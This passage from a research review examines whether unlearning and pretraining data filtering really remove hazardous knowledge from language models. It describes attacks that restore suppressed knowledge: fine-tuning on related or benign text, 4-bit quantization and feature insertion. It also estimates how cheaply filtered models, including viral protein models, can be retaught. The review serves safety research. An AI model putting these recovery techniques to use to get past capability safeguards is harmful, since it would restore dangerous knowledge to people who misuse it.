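Gradient ascent raises the model's error on the forget set, and used alone it has no natural stopping point. The error on a sentence can grow without limit, so the updates continue long after the model has stopped producing the sentence, and they damage whatever else the same weights do. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that plain gradient ascent brought a model's score on the forget set to zero and its score on the retain set to zero as well. Developers therefore add a second term:

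loss = −(error on the forget set) + α · (error on the retain set)

Training lowers this loss, which raises the first error and keeps the second low. A larger α protects the retained material more strongly. Researchers call this version gradient difference. A related method, negative preference optimization (NPO), treats the forget set as examples of bad answers and makes them less likely than they were in the original model.

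Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) targets a model's internal representations instead of its answers. Engineers train one or a few layers partway through the network so that hazardous text produces something like random noise there, while ordinary text produces the same representation as before. The later layers then get no useful input from hazardous text, but their weights don't change, so any knowledge they held is still there.

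A third approach trains the model on false statements. For each multiple-choice question, Deeb and Roger had a sentence written for every wrong option and trained the model on those sentences in the ordinary way. A model that learned them perfectly would, for example, accept every founding date for the WHO except the true one, so anyone who noticed which date it avoided would know the answer.

### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

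Deeb and Roger's experiment, in which they retrained a model on some of the facts it had unlearned (called T) and examined it on the others (called V), is still the clearest test of whether such methods remove anything. They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B, an open-weight language model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, and used four data sets:

- Years asks when major events of the twentieth century happened.
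- MMLU is a large collection of exam questions. Deeb and Roger sorted its subjects into ten categories with little in common and used five of them as material to retain.
- WMDP-Deduped comes from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. They cut 3,260 questions on biology and cybersecurity down to 785, so that no question would help with another.
- Random Birthdays pairs invented names with invented years of birth, which they first had to teach the model by fine-tuning.

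Each data set supplied five parts of 157 questions. Four parts (628 questions) formed T, and the fifth formed V. Unlearning used plain sentences, while retraining and evaluation used multiple-choice questions, because a method that removes a fact should remove it in every format.

Anyone can make a model forget by wrecking it, so the main results cover only models that had lost at most 5% of their accuracy on the retained material. Deeb and Roger then calculated a recovery rate:

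recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T) ÷ (accuracy on V of the original model after retraining on T)

The original model gets the same retraining because training on 628 practice questions also makes a model better at taking this kind of test. Dividing by the original model's retrained score cancels that benefit.

For the three data sets of facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% whether the unlearning method was gradient difference, RMU or training on wrong answers. This rate slightly overstates the recovery, because guessing among four options earns 25%. If the original model scored 80%, for example, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 70%, and the unlearned model would have regained about 83% of the original's lead over guessing.

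Retraining on T could not have taught the model V. In the Years data, for example, knowing that the video game Pac-Man came out in 1980 doesn't help anyone work out when Juan Carlos I became king of Spain. For the fourth data set, a test on the control model, which had never seen the birthdays, confirmed this. But the same procedure suppressed both T and V. Retraining makes the model give the answers in T again, and the change carries over to V.

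Deeb and Roger made the unlearning harsher to test whether the retain term, which holds the model close to its original state, was preventing thorough removal. With RMU on the Years data, retraining still brought back most of the forgotten dates after unlearning had lowered the model's accuracy on retained material to 25%. Gradient ascent with no retain term often gave the same result.

They also built a harder case by teaching a model invented birthdays while training only the first half of its layers, then unlearning some of them while training only the second half, so the knowledge had to remain in the first half. The retain set consisted of other invented birthdays, which pushed the model to hide particular people's dates instead of birthdays in general. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on T raised it to 83%. So the test can detect hidden individual facts,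 at least in a model built for the purpose.

### Facts from fine-tuning behave differently

The result differed on Random Birthdays, where RMU again had a high recovery rate but gradient difference and training on wrong answers had rates below 35%. Guessing alone would give at least 25% on this measure, so these two methods seem to have removed most of the knowledge that fine-tuning had added.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively shallow changes, which further training can reverse. During pretraining, a model sees a fact in many documents and wordings over a long period, so there may be no single shallow change to reverse. They have only one data set of this kind, and the result depended on its details. In an earlier version, some names appeared twice with different birthdays, and the knowledge came back. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, they replaced the repeated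 names and the recovery mostly disappeared.

TOFU, a popular benchmark, consists of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on these, then try to make it unlearn some of them. Because TOFU tests knowledge added by fine-tuning, success on it may be weak evidence that a method can remove a hazardous fact learned in pretraining, but failure is stronger evidence that the method can't.

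### Harmless text that brings knowledge back

Deeb and Roger retrained their models on part of what the models had unlearned. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on loosely related text could also restore unlearned knowledge. In one experiment, they trained a model on the Harry Potter novels, made it unlearn them, and then fine-tuned it on passages about other characters that never mention Hermione Granger. After light unlearning, the model produced her name again in more than 70% of cases, but this rate fell with deeper unlearning.

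For hazardous knowledge, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models on general public information about the subject that contained no answers to the test questions. Another language model scored the answers from 1 to 10. The average score rose from 1.27 after unlearning by gradient ascent to 6.2 after the fine-tuning, close to the level before unlearning. Such a scoring model favors answers that look relevant, so the score doesn't establish that they were correct. After unlearning with RMU, the knowledge returned easily in multiple-choice tests, but they could not get the model to complete sentences with it.

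Hu and colleagues showed the mechanism more plainly in a toy experiment. They trained a model on lists of first names in which "Anthony" was repeatedly followed by "Mark", used gradient ascent to make it unlearn the lists, and then fine-tuned it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". If the pair had occurred seven times in a list, the model eventually completed it every time, although "Mark" never appeared in the fine-tuning text. The rate was 23% with three occurrences and zero with one. Unlearning had made both names unlikely without removing the association between them. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a candidate theory along these lines, though it doesn't cover RMU. In this theory, updates from related text happen to affect answers that contain the knowledge more strongly than answers that don't.

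Hu and colleagues concluded that recovery depends on how close the new training text is in topic to the unlearned material, as did a later paper on the BLUR benchmark. Yoon and colleagues dispute this in their study of benign relearning. BLUR's text collections differed in size, so the model sometimes got more training from the on-topic text. With equal training and the best score from each run, most of the on-topic text's advantage disappeared. On the Harry Potter questions, even "Lorem ipsum" filler text restored about as much knowledge as text about Harry Potter.

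They attribute the recovery to similar sentence structure. They took a model trained on TOFU, made it unlearn ten authors, and tried to recover the authors' full names with two fine-tuning sets. The first asked other things about the same ten people, such as where they were born. The second asked for the full names of different authors, in the same wording as the forgotten questions. They measured similarity in wording by the number of single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into another, scaled so that 1 means identical. The average similarity to the forgotten questions was 0.23 for the first set and 0.45 for the second. The second set recovered more names with all three unlearning methods they tried. After thorough gradient ascent, only the second set recovered any names, and it did so quickly.

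The unlearned names return because the model had largely lost only the ability to begin the sentence that contains them. In an answer that starts "The full name of the author is…", those opening words recur in every answer, and only the name is secret. Yoon and colleagues measured the model's error on each part separately, and unlearning had raised it far more on the recurring phrase than on the name. Any text that restores the opening therefore restores the name as well.

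As a remedy, Yoon and colleagues paraphrased the target questions in many ways before unlearning them. The error then rose about equally on phrases and names, and once the unlearning had gone far enough, the fine-tuning that had previously restored the knowledge recovered none of it. The model also kept more of its other knowledge. This is an improvement, but they showed it mainly on facts about invented authors, which the model had learned through fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger found such facts the easiest to remove.

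### Compression brings knowledge back without any training

When unlearned knowledge returns after fine-tuning, one can always suspect that the new text helped restore it. Quantization by plain rounding avoids this doubt because it uses only the model's weights. Engineers routinely quantize models before release, storing each weight in fewer bits to make the model smaller. By the data-processing inequality, if the compressed model has information about a fact, the original model had at least as much.

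Zhang and colleagues applied six variants of gradient ascent and NPO to models trained on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels, then rounded the weights to 4 bits. With methods that included some protection for the material to be retained, the models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they should have lost, but had 83% after rounding. One model's continuations of passages from the novels scored 99.8 for similarity to the real text before unlearning and 13.0 after it. Rounding raised the score to 75.6, compared with 85.3 for the original model rounded in the same way. A model trained without the novels scored 14.3 before rounding and 13.6 after it, so rounding alone doesn't produce the text.

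Their explanation is arithmetical. Rounding to N bits replaces a weight w by

Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

Suppose the largest weight in a group is 200. With 4 bits the step Δ is 25, and with 8 bits it is about 1.56. If unlearning moves a weight from 30 to 33, both values round to 25 in the 4-bit model, which erases the change. In the 8-bit model they round to about 29.7 and 32.8, so most of the change remains. Unlearning methods make small changes to avoid damaging the rest of the model, so 4-bit rounding tends to erase them. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that 8-bit compression had little effect. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) gives the same explanation.

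A later retest found a much weaker effect. In *Forgetting That Sticks*, Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) trained two newer 8-billion-parameter models to unlearn hazardous knowledge, then compressed them to 4 bits in a different format. Gradient ascent lowered Llama 3.1's accuracy on the biology questions from 76% to 26%, and compression raised it only to 31%. The largest rise for any unlearning method on either model was about 13 percentage points.

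That is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the rounding explanation, since Sadhu and colleagues calculate that the typical change to a weight was between 47 and 828 times smaller than a rounding step. If rounding had cancelled all those changes, accuracy would have gone most of the way back to 76%. Some weights may lie close enough to a rounding boundary for small changes to push them across. When a change is 1/47 of a step, about 2% of evenly spread weights cross into the next step, and each moves by a whole step. The average movement stays the same but becomes much noisier. Whether the suppression survives this noise may depend on the model and on how far the unlearning went. The 83% therefore shows that compression can undo unlearning almost completely, but the same rate shouldn't be expected everywhere.

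### Image classifiers and the need for a control

Jang tested 12 unlearning methods by looking for surviving knowledge inside an image classifier that had learned to recognise ten kinds of object. The class to be forgotten was birds in one data set and petrol pumps in another. Jang used a sparse autoencoder to find the features that respond to birds. A sparse autoencoder breaks a representation down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Jang then took the bird features' values from the original model, amplified them, and inserted them into the unlearned model. If the unlearned model then recognised birds, its later layers could still use those features.

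The unlearned knowledge returned with most of the methods. One model labelled no birds correctly after training on random labels, but got all of them right after the restoration. The main exception was a method that resets some of the layers, where accuracy stayed at zero.

The restored information in these results comes from the original model, so the test is closer to reteaching than to relearning, as this report uses those terms. It shows that the final layers of the network can still use the features for "bird", which is evidence of suppression there, but not that the unlearned model would compute those features on its own. A network with reset layers may also fail the test merely because those layers can't use the original model's features.

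As a control, Jang also retrained a model on data without any birds, and restoration raised even this model's accuracy on birds from zero to between 96% and 100%. The model had started from a network pretrained on a huge general image collection, and Jang attributes the result to features from that pretraining, which remained after retraining had removed the label.

Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, avoid the borrowed features. Their audit uses only the unlearned model and the name of the missing class. It generates artificial representations, labels those the model is least sure about as the missing class, and retrains only the final layer. They compare ten methods with a model that never saw the class, and count only recovery beyond that model's as strong evidence. For methods that appear in both studies, the results on the image collection CIFAR-10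 are as follows:

| Method | Accuracy on birds after restoring features (Jang) | Average accuracy on the missing class after retraining the last layer (Dehghani and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class | 99.6% | 32.7% |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 94.0% | 32.0% |
| Random labels | 100% | 71.6% |
| SalUn | 96.3% | 80.9% |
| SCRUB | 100% | 33.2% |
| Bad Teacher | 0.6% | 96.2% |

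Jang's figures are the highest among three layers. SCRUB looks like pure suppression in the first column and like the retrained control in the second, while Bad Teacher shows the reverse. The two studies used different networks and different tests. One tested whether later layers can still use the old features, and the other tested whether earlier layers still separate the class from the others. A method can pass either test and fail the other, so "recoverable" means little unless the test is named. In the second study, many methods exceed the retrained control's score by a wide margin.

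### Unlearning and untraining

Part of the disagreement may arise because "unlearning" is used for two different goals. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) proposes separate names for them. Untraining should produce a model like one trained on the training data D without the forget set S. Unlearning should produce a model like one trained on D without S_full, which contains every example of the concept or behaviour that S illustrates. S may be only a small sample of S_full.

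Untraining and unlearning can have very different results. If S contains ten ordinary pictures of cats out of a million, untraining them should change almost nothing, because the model can learn the same thing from the remaining pictures. Unlearning cats from those ten should leave a model that can't recognise cats. Developers need untraining to fulfil a deletion request and unlearning to remove hazardous knowledge. Earlier researchers had encountered this difference when they tried to repair models trained on corrupted data. Methods that worked when the forget set held all the corrupted examples failed badly when the developers had found only some of them.

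Triantafillou and colleagues argue that the existing terms "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning" don't make clear whether they describe what goes into the procedure or what comes out. They also argue that it isn't enough for each paper to state its own goal, because results are hard to compare without shared definitions. Their terminology clashes with that of Yoon, Jun and No, who propose reserving "unlearning" for exactly what they call "untraining". The definition Triantafillou and colleagues give is also hard to apply to a general ability such as detecting edges in images, because there is no obvious set of examples to leave out.

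The distinction between untraining and unlearning excuses some of the failures, because a model that has untrained one document may properly keep a fact that other documents also contain. But it doesn't excuse Deeb and Roger's results. Their forget sentences were newly written paraphrases of facts that the model had learned elsewhere, so perfect untraining would have left its answers unchanged. The methods instead made the answers much worse, and they also failed at unlearning because the knowledge could still be recovered. Triantafillou and colleagues set aside the question of suppression versus removal, which arises for both goals.

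### When users cannot alter the weights

Most of these recoveries involve retraining the model, rounding its weights or inserting features into its layers, which ordinary customers who can only type questions into a chatbot can't do. Deeb and Roger concede that safety may not strictly require removal, since a model could in principle resist every jailbreak while still containing the knowledge. Hu and colleagues note that their method needs access to either the weights or a fine-tuning service, and that filtering prompts would be a simple defence against it.

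A company that doesn't release its model's weights can also restore unlearning that fine-tuning has reversed. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) found that none of the methods it tested, including its own, withstood fine-tuning aimed at reversing them. But the paper's own method stores the unlearning as a change to the weights, which the provider can add again with little effort after each customer's fine-tuning.

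This is a good defence for a closed model, with some conditions. Suppression must also hold against questions, and RMU has a poor record against jailbreaks. Deeb and Roger prefer to aim for removal partly because resistance to jailbreaks is hard to measure and researchers have often overestimated it. A provider that sells fine-tuning also has to screen for more than the forbidden subject. Yoon and colleagues point out that harmless questions in the right form would pass a topic filter, and that rejecting them would annoy legitimate customers. Compression is a risk even without an attacker, because providers compress models themselves to save money. Testing the full-sized model doesn't show whether the 4-bit version they serve still suppresses the knowledge.

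For a model with published weights, the defence doesn't apply. The developer can neither filter the prompts nor put the unlearning back.

### Methods that claim to last

Some researchers have tried to make unlearning harder to undo by distilling an unlearned model into a fresh network or confining the knowledge to a removable module. RepNoise, one of several other attempts, adds noise to harmful representations throughout the network so that fine-tuning can't easily restore them. Deeb and Roger retrained a RepNoise model on T, searching more extensively than usual for training settings, and reached the same accuracy on V as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

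To make unlearning withstand compression, Zhang and colleagues made larger changes in the parts of the network most involved with the forget set. This greatly reduced how much unlearned material from the Harry Potter novels came back, but it also made the results unstable, and one model's score on a test of truthfulness dropped from 35.1 to 0.2. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* instead uses a technique that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. Hu and colleagues had found that fine-tuning restores unlearned knowledge particularly easily in models unlearned this way, so a method may gain resistance to compression but lose resistance to fine-tuning.

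Sadhu and colleagues' method, MANSU, traces which parts of the network contribute most to the forbidden answers and edits only about 3% of the weights. It then enlarges every change that is too small to survive rounding. Llama 3.1's accuracy on the biology questions fell from 76% to 43%, and then to 39% after compression. Its general knowledge declined little, with MMLU accuracy falling from 60% to 57%. When Sadhu and colleagues repeated the tracing afterwards, they found that the original pathway had largely broken up, whereas a method that only redirects the output left it intact. This is the best evidence so far of unlearning that survives compression. But 39% is well above the 25% expected from guessing, so some of the knowledge remains, and the main experiments don't include retraining on related facts.

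Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, tried to make a model unlearn everything it knew about a particular person. They found the direction in the model's representations that distinguishes prompts about that person from prompts about others, weakened it, and trained the resulting behaviour into an adapter, a small set of weights added to the original ones. They then questioned the model indirectly, using aliases, descriptions, other languages and conversations over several turns. These questions recovered information in 64% of cases before unlearning and 20% after, compared with 54% to 75% after unlearning with four rival methods.

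Mahmood and colleagues also measured how much probability the model gave to words associated with the person at the start of its answers. In one model with 8 billion parameters, that probability rose to six times its original level even though the person's name never appeared in the output, so the model would have passed a test that looked only for the name. Even for the models where both measures fell, they say they have shown only that the representation weakened, and they don't guarantee irreversible deletion. The original weights remain underneath the adapter, and anyone who receives the two separately can run the model without the adapter.

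## What filtering training data achieves and what it costs to undo

Filtering, unlike unlearning, acts on the training text. A developer can leave out whole documents or only certain words within them.

### Leaving out whole documents

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep language models from learning biology that borders on biological weapons. They used the biology part of WMDP, whose questions cover related knowledge that is fairly harmless in itself. The benchmark's makers also supply two sets of scientific papers, one on the risky subjects and one on biology in general. The filter works as follows:

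1. A language model reads 15,231 of the risky papers and lists their specialist terms. After the researchers had weeded out terms that are also common elsewhere, 6,178 remained.
2. A program looks for these terms in every training document. It keeps any document that contains fewer than two of them, which was about 92% of the total.
3. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled examples, reads the remaining documents and estimates how likely each one is to be relevant. The researchers discarded any document to which it gave more than about a 1% chance.

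The third step is there because the word list flags many irrelevant documents. On a test collection that included ordinary web pages, the list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. Articles about the economic effects of COVID-19 were a common false alarm.

O'Brien and colleagues built a "strong" filter that skips the classifier and discards everything the word list flags, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents. Their "weak" filter uses the classifier only for the last 50 billion tokens of training, which are richer in science. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. The filtered models trained on a little of their text more than once to replace what was removed. Filtering added less than 1% to the compute.

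### Leaving out single words

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole long article, even if only one paragraph matters. Short passages can teach a model a surprising amount. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, learned some basic French from English training documents, apparently because they quoted French phrases.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models were too small to learn anything dangerous, and they tried to preserve the models' knowledge of related subjects such as biology.

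To label the tokens, they ran a sparse autoencoder on an existing language model and picked out 600 features that respond to medical content. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, to cover all of "insert the catheter", not just the last word. This was too slow for a whole training corpus, so they trained a small classifier on the labels. It uses the text on both sides of each token, because a word like "virus" may refer to medicine or to computer security.

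A developer can do two things with the tokens that the classifier marks:

- With loss masking, the model still reads the medical words as context, but training skips every adjustment that would make it better at predicting them.
- With removal, a placeholder also takes the place of each medical word, so the model never reads it.

Loss masking keeps sentences intact, but the model may still learn something about the masked words because they remain in its input. Removing the words prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

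Rathi and Radford compared token and document filters on models with 521 million parameters, discarding between 3% and 50% of all tokens. When both filters made the models equally worse at medicine, token filtering reduced their performance in biology less. But token filtering depends on accurate labels, and it became much less effective when they deliberately added even a small number of errors to the classifier's output.

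### What filtered models fail to learn

People can answer many WMDP questions without knowing any biology, which complicates testing a filtered model. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 405 questions from the multiple-choice test because three other language models answered them correctly from the options alone. They also ran a version that presents each answer to the model separately and counts the one to which it assigns the highest probability as its choice. Guessing scores 25% on both versions and on MMLU.

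| Model | WMDP biology, multiple choice | WMDP biology, answers rated separately | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

General ability hardly changed, although the filter discarded a lot of harmless text. On the risky subjects, the filtered models scored close to chance when they rated each answer separately, but 9 or 10 points above chance on multiple choice. Some of those extra points probably come from shortcuts that the screening missed, since real knowledge should help in both formats. They could also reflect weak knowledge from documents that got past the filter.

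The filtered models might have done badly only because their training data contained fewer exam questions. To check, O'Brien and colleagues trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 practice questions, after removing any that the word list flagged. Both improved by about two points, so the gap between them remained. A more serious limitation is that the unfiltered model also had limited expertise. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size with much more training, gets about 65% on the same multiple-choice questions.

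Rathi and Radford measured the effect on medicine as a compute slowdown. They estimated how much computing an unfiltered model would need to match a filtered model's error on medical articles. At 1.8 billion parameters, their largest model size, a model trained with token removal had the same error as an unfiltered one trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

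The 7,000 figure is probably rough. Their smallest model had 61 million parameters, and if they followed the usual rule of increasing data in proportion to model size, it would have used about 900 times less compute than the largest. A ratio of 7,000 would then have to be extrapolated beyond the range they trained. Token filtering also acts directly on the error on medical words, so they tested the models on exams and open questions too. Filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. On health questions that people commonly search for, token filtering cut the correctness of the answers by a factor of ten or more, and one answer began by saying that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

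The slowdown grew with model size. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in protein models, in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. The models learn to fill in letters that researchers have hidden, and they can also predict how a mutation will affect a protein.

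Maiwald and colleagues trained models in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on almost 50 million sequences, and trained others without viral proteins. Their strictest filter also removed close relatives of viral proteins, for a total of 4.8% of the sequences. The filtered models were worse than the unfiltered ones at filling in viral proteins, and the gap grew with model size. On other proteins, the two performed practically the same.

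The gap grows because unfiltered models improve more with size. From the smallest size to the largest, the rank correlation between predictions of viral mutations and laboratory results rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered model, but by only 0.071 for a model trained without viral proteins. On non-viral proteins, the two improved almost equally, by 0.232 and 0.231. The damage was very uneven across viral families. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about three quarters of the largest model's loss on the fill-in task, whereas its mutation predictions for the influenza family barely changed.

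Filtering seems to work less well against bad behaviour than against knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. Compared with an unfiltered model, these were only slightly harder to fine-tune to comply with harmful requests, and a few examples in the prompt could more easily get them to behave badly. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts because these come from a small share of documents, whereas a model needs no particular fact to be rude or willing to help with a crime. That is plausible, though the models filtered for toxic and harmful text had only 1.7 billion parameters.

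### Fine-tuning on unrelated text

In ordinary tests, filtering is not obviously better than suppressing knowledge after training. O'Brien and colleagues compared it with circuit breaking, one of the strongest suppression methods, and circuit breaking scored slightly better on multiple-choice questions. Circuit breaking adds small sets of weights to several layers and trains them to leave the model's representations of ordinary text unchanged, while turning its representations of text on the forbidden subject at right angles to the originals so that later layers can't use them.

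Fine-tuning on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, quickly restored the circuit-broken models' biology knowledge. The filtered models' scores did not change, even after more than 10,000 steps.

The filtered models serve as the control. They were given the same articles and learned no measurable biology from them, so the circuit-broken models must have been relearning knowledge they had all along.

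Another test gave a less clear result. O'Brien and colleagues searched for small changes to a model's internal representations that would make it answer correctly. These changes raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores surprisingly far, but did not raise their scores when the models rated each answer separately. The researchers suspect that the changes brought out general tricks for multiple-choice tests. If the models had known the biology, both scores should have risen.

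### When the prompt supplies the facts

O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether filtered models can use the missing facts when the prompt supplies them. They took 1,000 abstracts of papers from the risky set and had another language model write a question about each. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstract, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included it.

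This matters for AI systems that can search the web, because the search may return what the filter left out. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can use the search tool can also read the results without the model's help. That is fair for a question whose answer is in one abstract, but less so for a task that requires understanding and combining many papers. They also point out that a company that keeps its weights private could benefit by connecting a filtered model to a restricted library that only trusted users can access.

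Adding circuit breaking to filtered models helped with this problem. They failed the questions even when given the abstract, because circuit breaking scrambles the model's representation of the text as it reads. But the protection was as easy to remove as before, and every model could answer the open-book questions after fine-tuning on the risky papers.

A developer might instead train a filtered model to refuse questions about the missing subject. This could fail if a model has to know a subject to recognise it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions but answer ordinary requests. The token-filtered model refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and rarely refused ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model learned to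 tell words it had trained on from words it had not. If so, it could refuse the whole subject but not treat its branches differently, and their filtered models did have trouble telling neurology from infectious disease.

### An attempt to plant false facts

A model that has learned false versions of certain facts might be harder to misuse than one that lacks those facts. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the risky papers in two ways. One version changed the technical details in ways a layperson wouldn't notice, and the other replaced much of the content with nonsense about the parts of a cell. They mixed these texts into the last phase of training.

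Training the models on false documents did not work. Multiple-choice scores rose slightly more slowly when O'Brien and colleagues later fine-tuned the models on the real papers, but other tests showed no benefit, and the false documents often raised the models' scores on the risky subjects. Since the documents couldn't have taught the correct facts, the researchers suspect that the biological vocabulary made the models better at guessing. They had also rewritten each paper separately, so the false claims were not consistent enough for a model to learn them as a coherent account. A more carefully written set of false documents might work better.

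### The price of reteaching

To test reteaching, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the risky papers for 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. None of the earlier tests they list went beyond 3,000 steps. The circuit-broken model returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small part of this training, while the filtered models improved more slowly.

The filtered models had not fully recovered when the experiment ended. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by the research group that trained the models, describes them as "noticeably worse" than the unfiltered model after all 305 million tokens. O'Brien likewise describes them as "still well below the no-filtering baseline". Nobody has measured how much more training would close the gap.

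Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such fine-tuning run takes about ten hours on a single H200, a high-end AI chip, and costs about 50 dollars. They conclude that someone could reverse the filter for less than 100 dollars. But they assume 305 million tokens are enough to recover the lost performance, which the original experiment does not support, so their estimate covers only a partial recovery. A full recovery would cost more, though even ten times as much would be tiny compared with the 476,000-dollar computing contract that paid for the project's pretraining runs.

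Rathi and Radford continued until their filtered models matched the unfiltered one on medical text. As a comparison, they applied the unlearning method RMU to an unfiltered model and fine-tuned that too. At 1.8 billion parameters, the models needed the following amounts of medical text, relative to RMU:

- 1.5 times as much after document filtering
- 3 times as much after loss masking
- 13 times as much after token removal.

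These numbers are small compared with a 7,000-fold slowdown. The slowdown measures how little medicine a model learns from text that contains almost none. When trained on medical articles, the model learns from them at roughly the normal rate, and its earlier training has already covered the language and much of the related science.

The factor of 1.5 for document filters is also hard to reconcile with O'Brien and colleagues' finding that their filter was more than ten times as resistant as circuit breaking. Part of the explanation may be the point at which recovery is measured. The RMU model's error on medical text fell steeply almost at once but took much longer to recover fully, so a comparison at full recovery makes RMU look better than one partway through. O'Brien and colleagues also set their filter to discard anything remotely suspicious, whereas Rathi and Radford balanced missed documents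 against false alarms.

Filtered protein models recovered fully, on average, after Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned them on the 434,907 viral sequences left out of their training. The tests used viral proteins that no model had seen. The table gives the cost of matching the unfiltered model at filling in hidden letters, for the group of viral proteins that took longest to recover. One exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. The paper reports the costs at 3 billion parameters, and the other costs and the token counts are calculated from its formulas and prices.

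| Parameters | Computing (exaFLOPs) | Tokens of viral protein | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | 0.26–0.39 billion | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | 0.92–1.05 billion | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | 0.79–1.31 billion | $47–79 |

The ranges reflect how often the researchers tested the models. The models regained the ability to predict mutation effects sooner, for about $16 to $23 at the largest size, though not perfectly for every virus. Recovery also made the models slightly worse at non-viral proteins.

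The fine-tuning clearly retaught the models, since it used the same sequences that the filter had removed. The filtered models also did not readily infer one viral family from others. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families from the training data, performance fell mainly on those and stayed about the same on the rest.

Fine-tuning the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins only raised its score on viral mutations from 0.141 to 0.214, which made up 63% of its original shortfall against the unfiltered model. This gain overstates how much the filtered model relearned, because the training teaches the task of predicting mutations and improves the unfiltered model too. When both models receive it, the gap between them shrinks only from about 0.116 to 0.091.

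### Do larger models cost more to reteach?

Rathi and Radford found that larger models need less fine-tuning, relative to their pretraining, to recover what was filtered out. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models need relatively more, and they note the contradiction.

Much of the difference between the two studies' results may come from dividing by the total amount of training text. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more training text, so a model with thirty times the parameters was trained on about thirty times as much. The amount of medical text needed for recovery could therefore rise with model size even as its share of the total fell. Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same 315 billion tokens, so any rise in the number of tokens needed is also a rise in the share.

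Even that rise is only partly established. The token counts in the table at least double between 150 and 650 million parameters, but the ranges for 650 million and 3 billion overlap, so the largest model may have needed no more viral data than the one before it. Its recovery still took more computing, because each token takes about four times as much in the larger model. If the amount of pretraining text had grown in step with model size, and the tokens needed for recovery had stayed the same, the share would have fallen at the largest size here too. This reconciles the two studies only roughly, since a model with a different amount of pretraining would also have had a different gap to close. The studies also differ in subject and network design.

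For someone who wants to undo a filter, the cost in dollars matters more than the relative cost. Among the protein models, the dollar cost rose faster than size, from about $1 to between $47 and $79 for a twentyfold increase in parameters. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that it could become an obstacle for much larger models. If the cost grew only in proportion to size from there, reteaching a model with 300 billion parameters would cost about $5,000 to $8,000. This estimate extrapolates far beyond three data points, but it gives an idea of how much the cost would have to rise to stop a determined group.

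### Why a cheap repair matters

One could argue that reteaching is not a failure of filtering. The filter was meant to keep knowledge out of the model, and it did. Anyone who puts the knowledge back must already have it, so they learn nothing new from the model.

This argument is much stronger for isolated facts than for abilities. Someone who fine-tunes a model on a paper to find out what it reported could have just read the paper. Most of the viral sequences that Maiwald and colleagues removed are in public databases, but a person who downloads them can't predict from the sequences alone how a mutation will affect a protein. The retrained model can, even for proteins that were not in the fine-tuning data. A developer who releases the weights of a filtered model therefore supplies most of what is needed for that ability. The rest takes less than 80 dollars and the work of collecting the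 data. Only one person has to do this, because they can publish the retrained model.

Tamper resistance is therefore separate from removal, because a model can lack a piece of knowledge entirely and still be easy to teach. Some researchers are trying to make that teaching harder. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, report that filtering combined with suppressing the subject during pretraining takes more than twenty times as much effort to undo as filtering alone.

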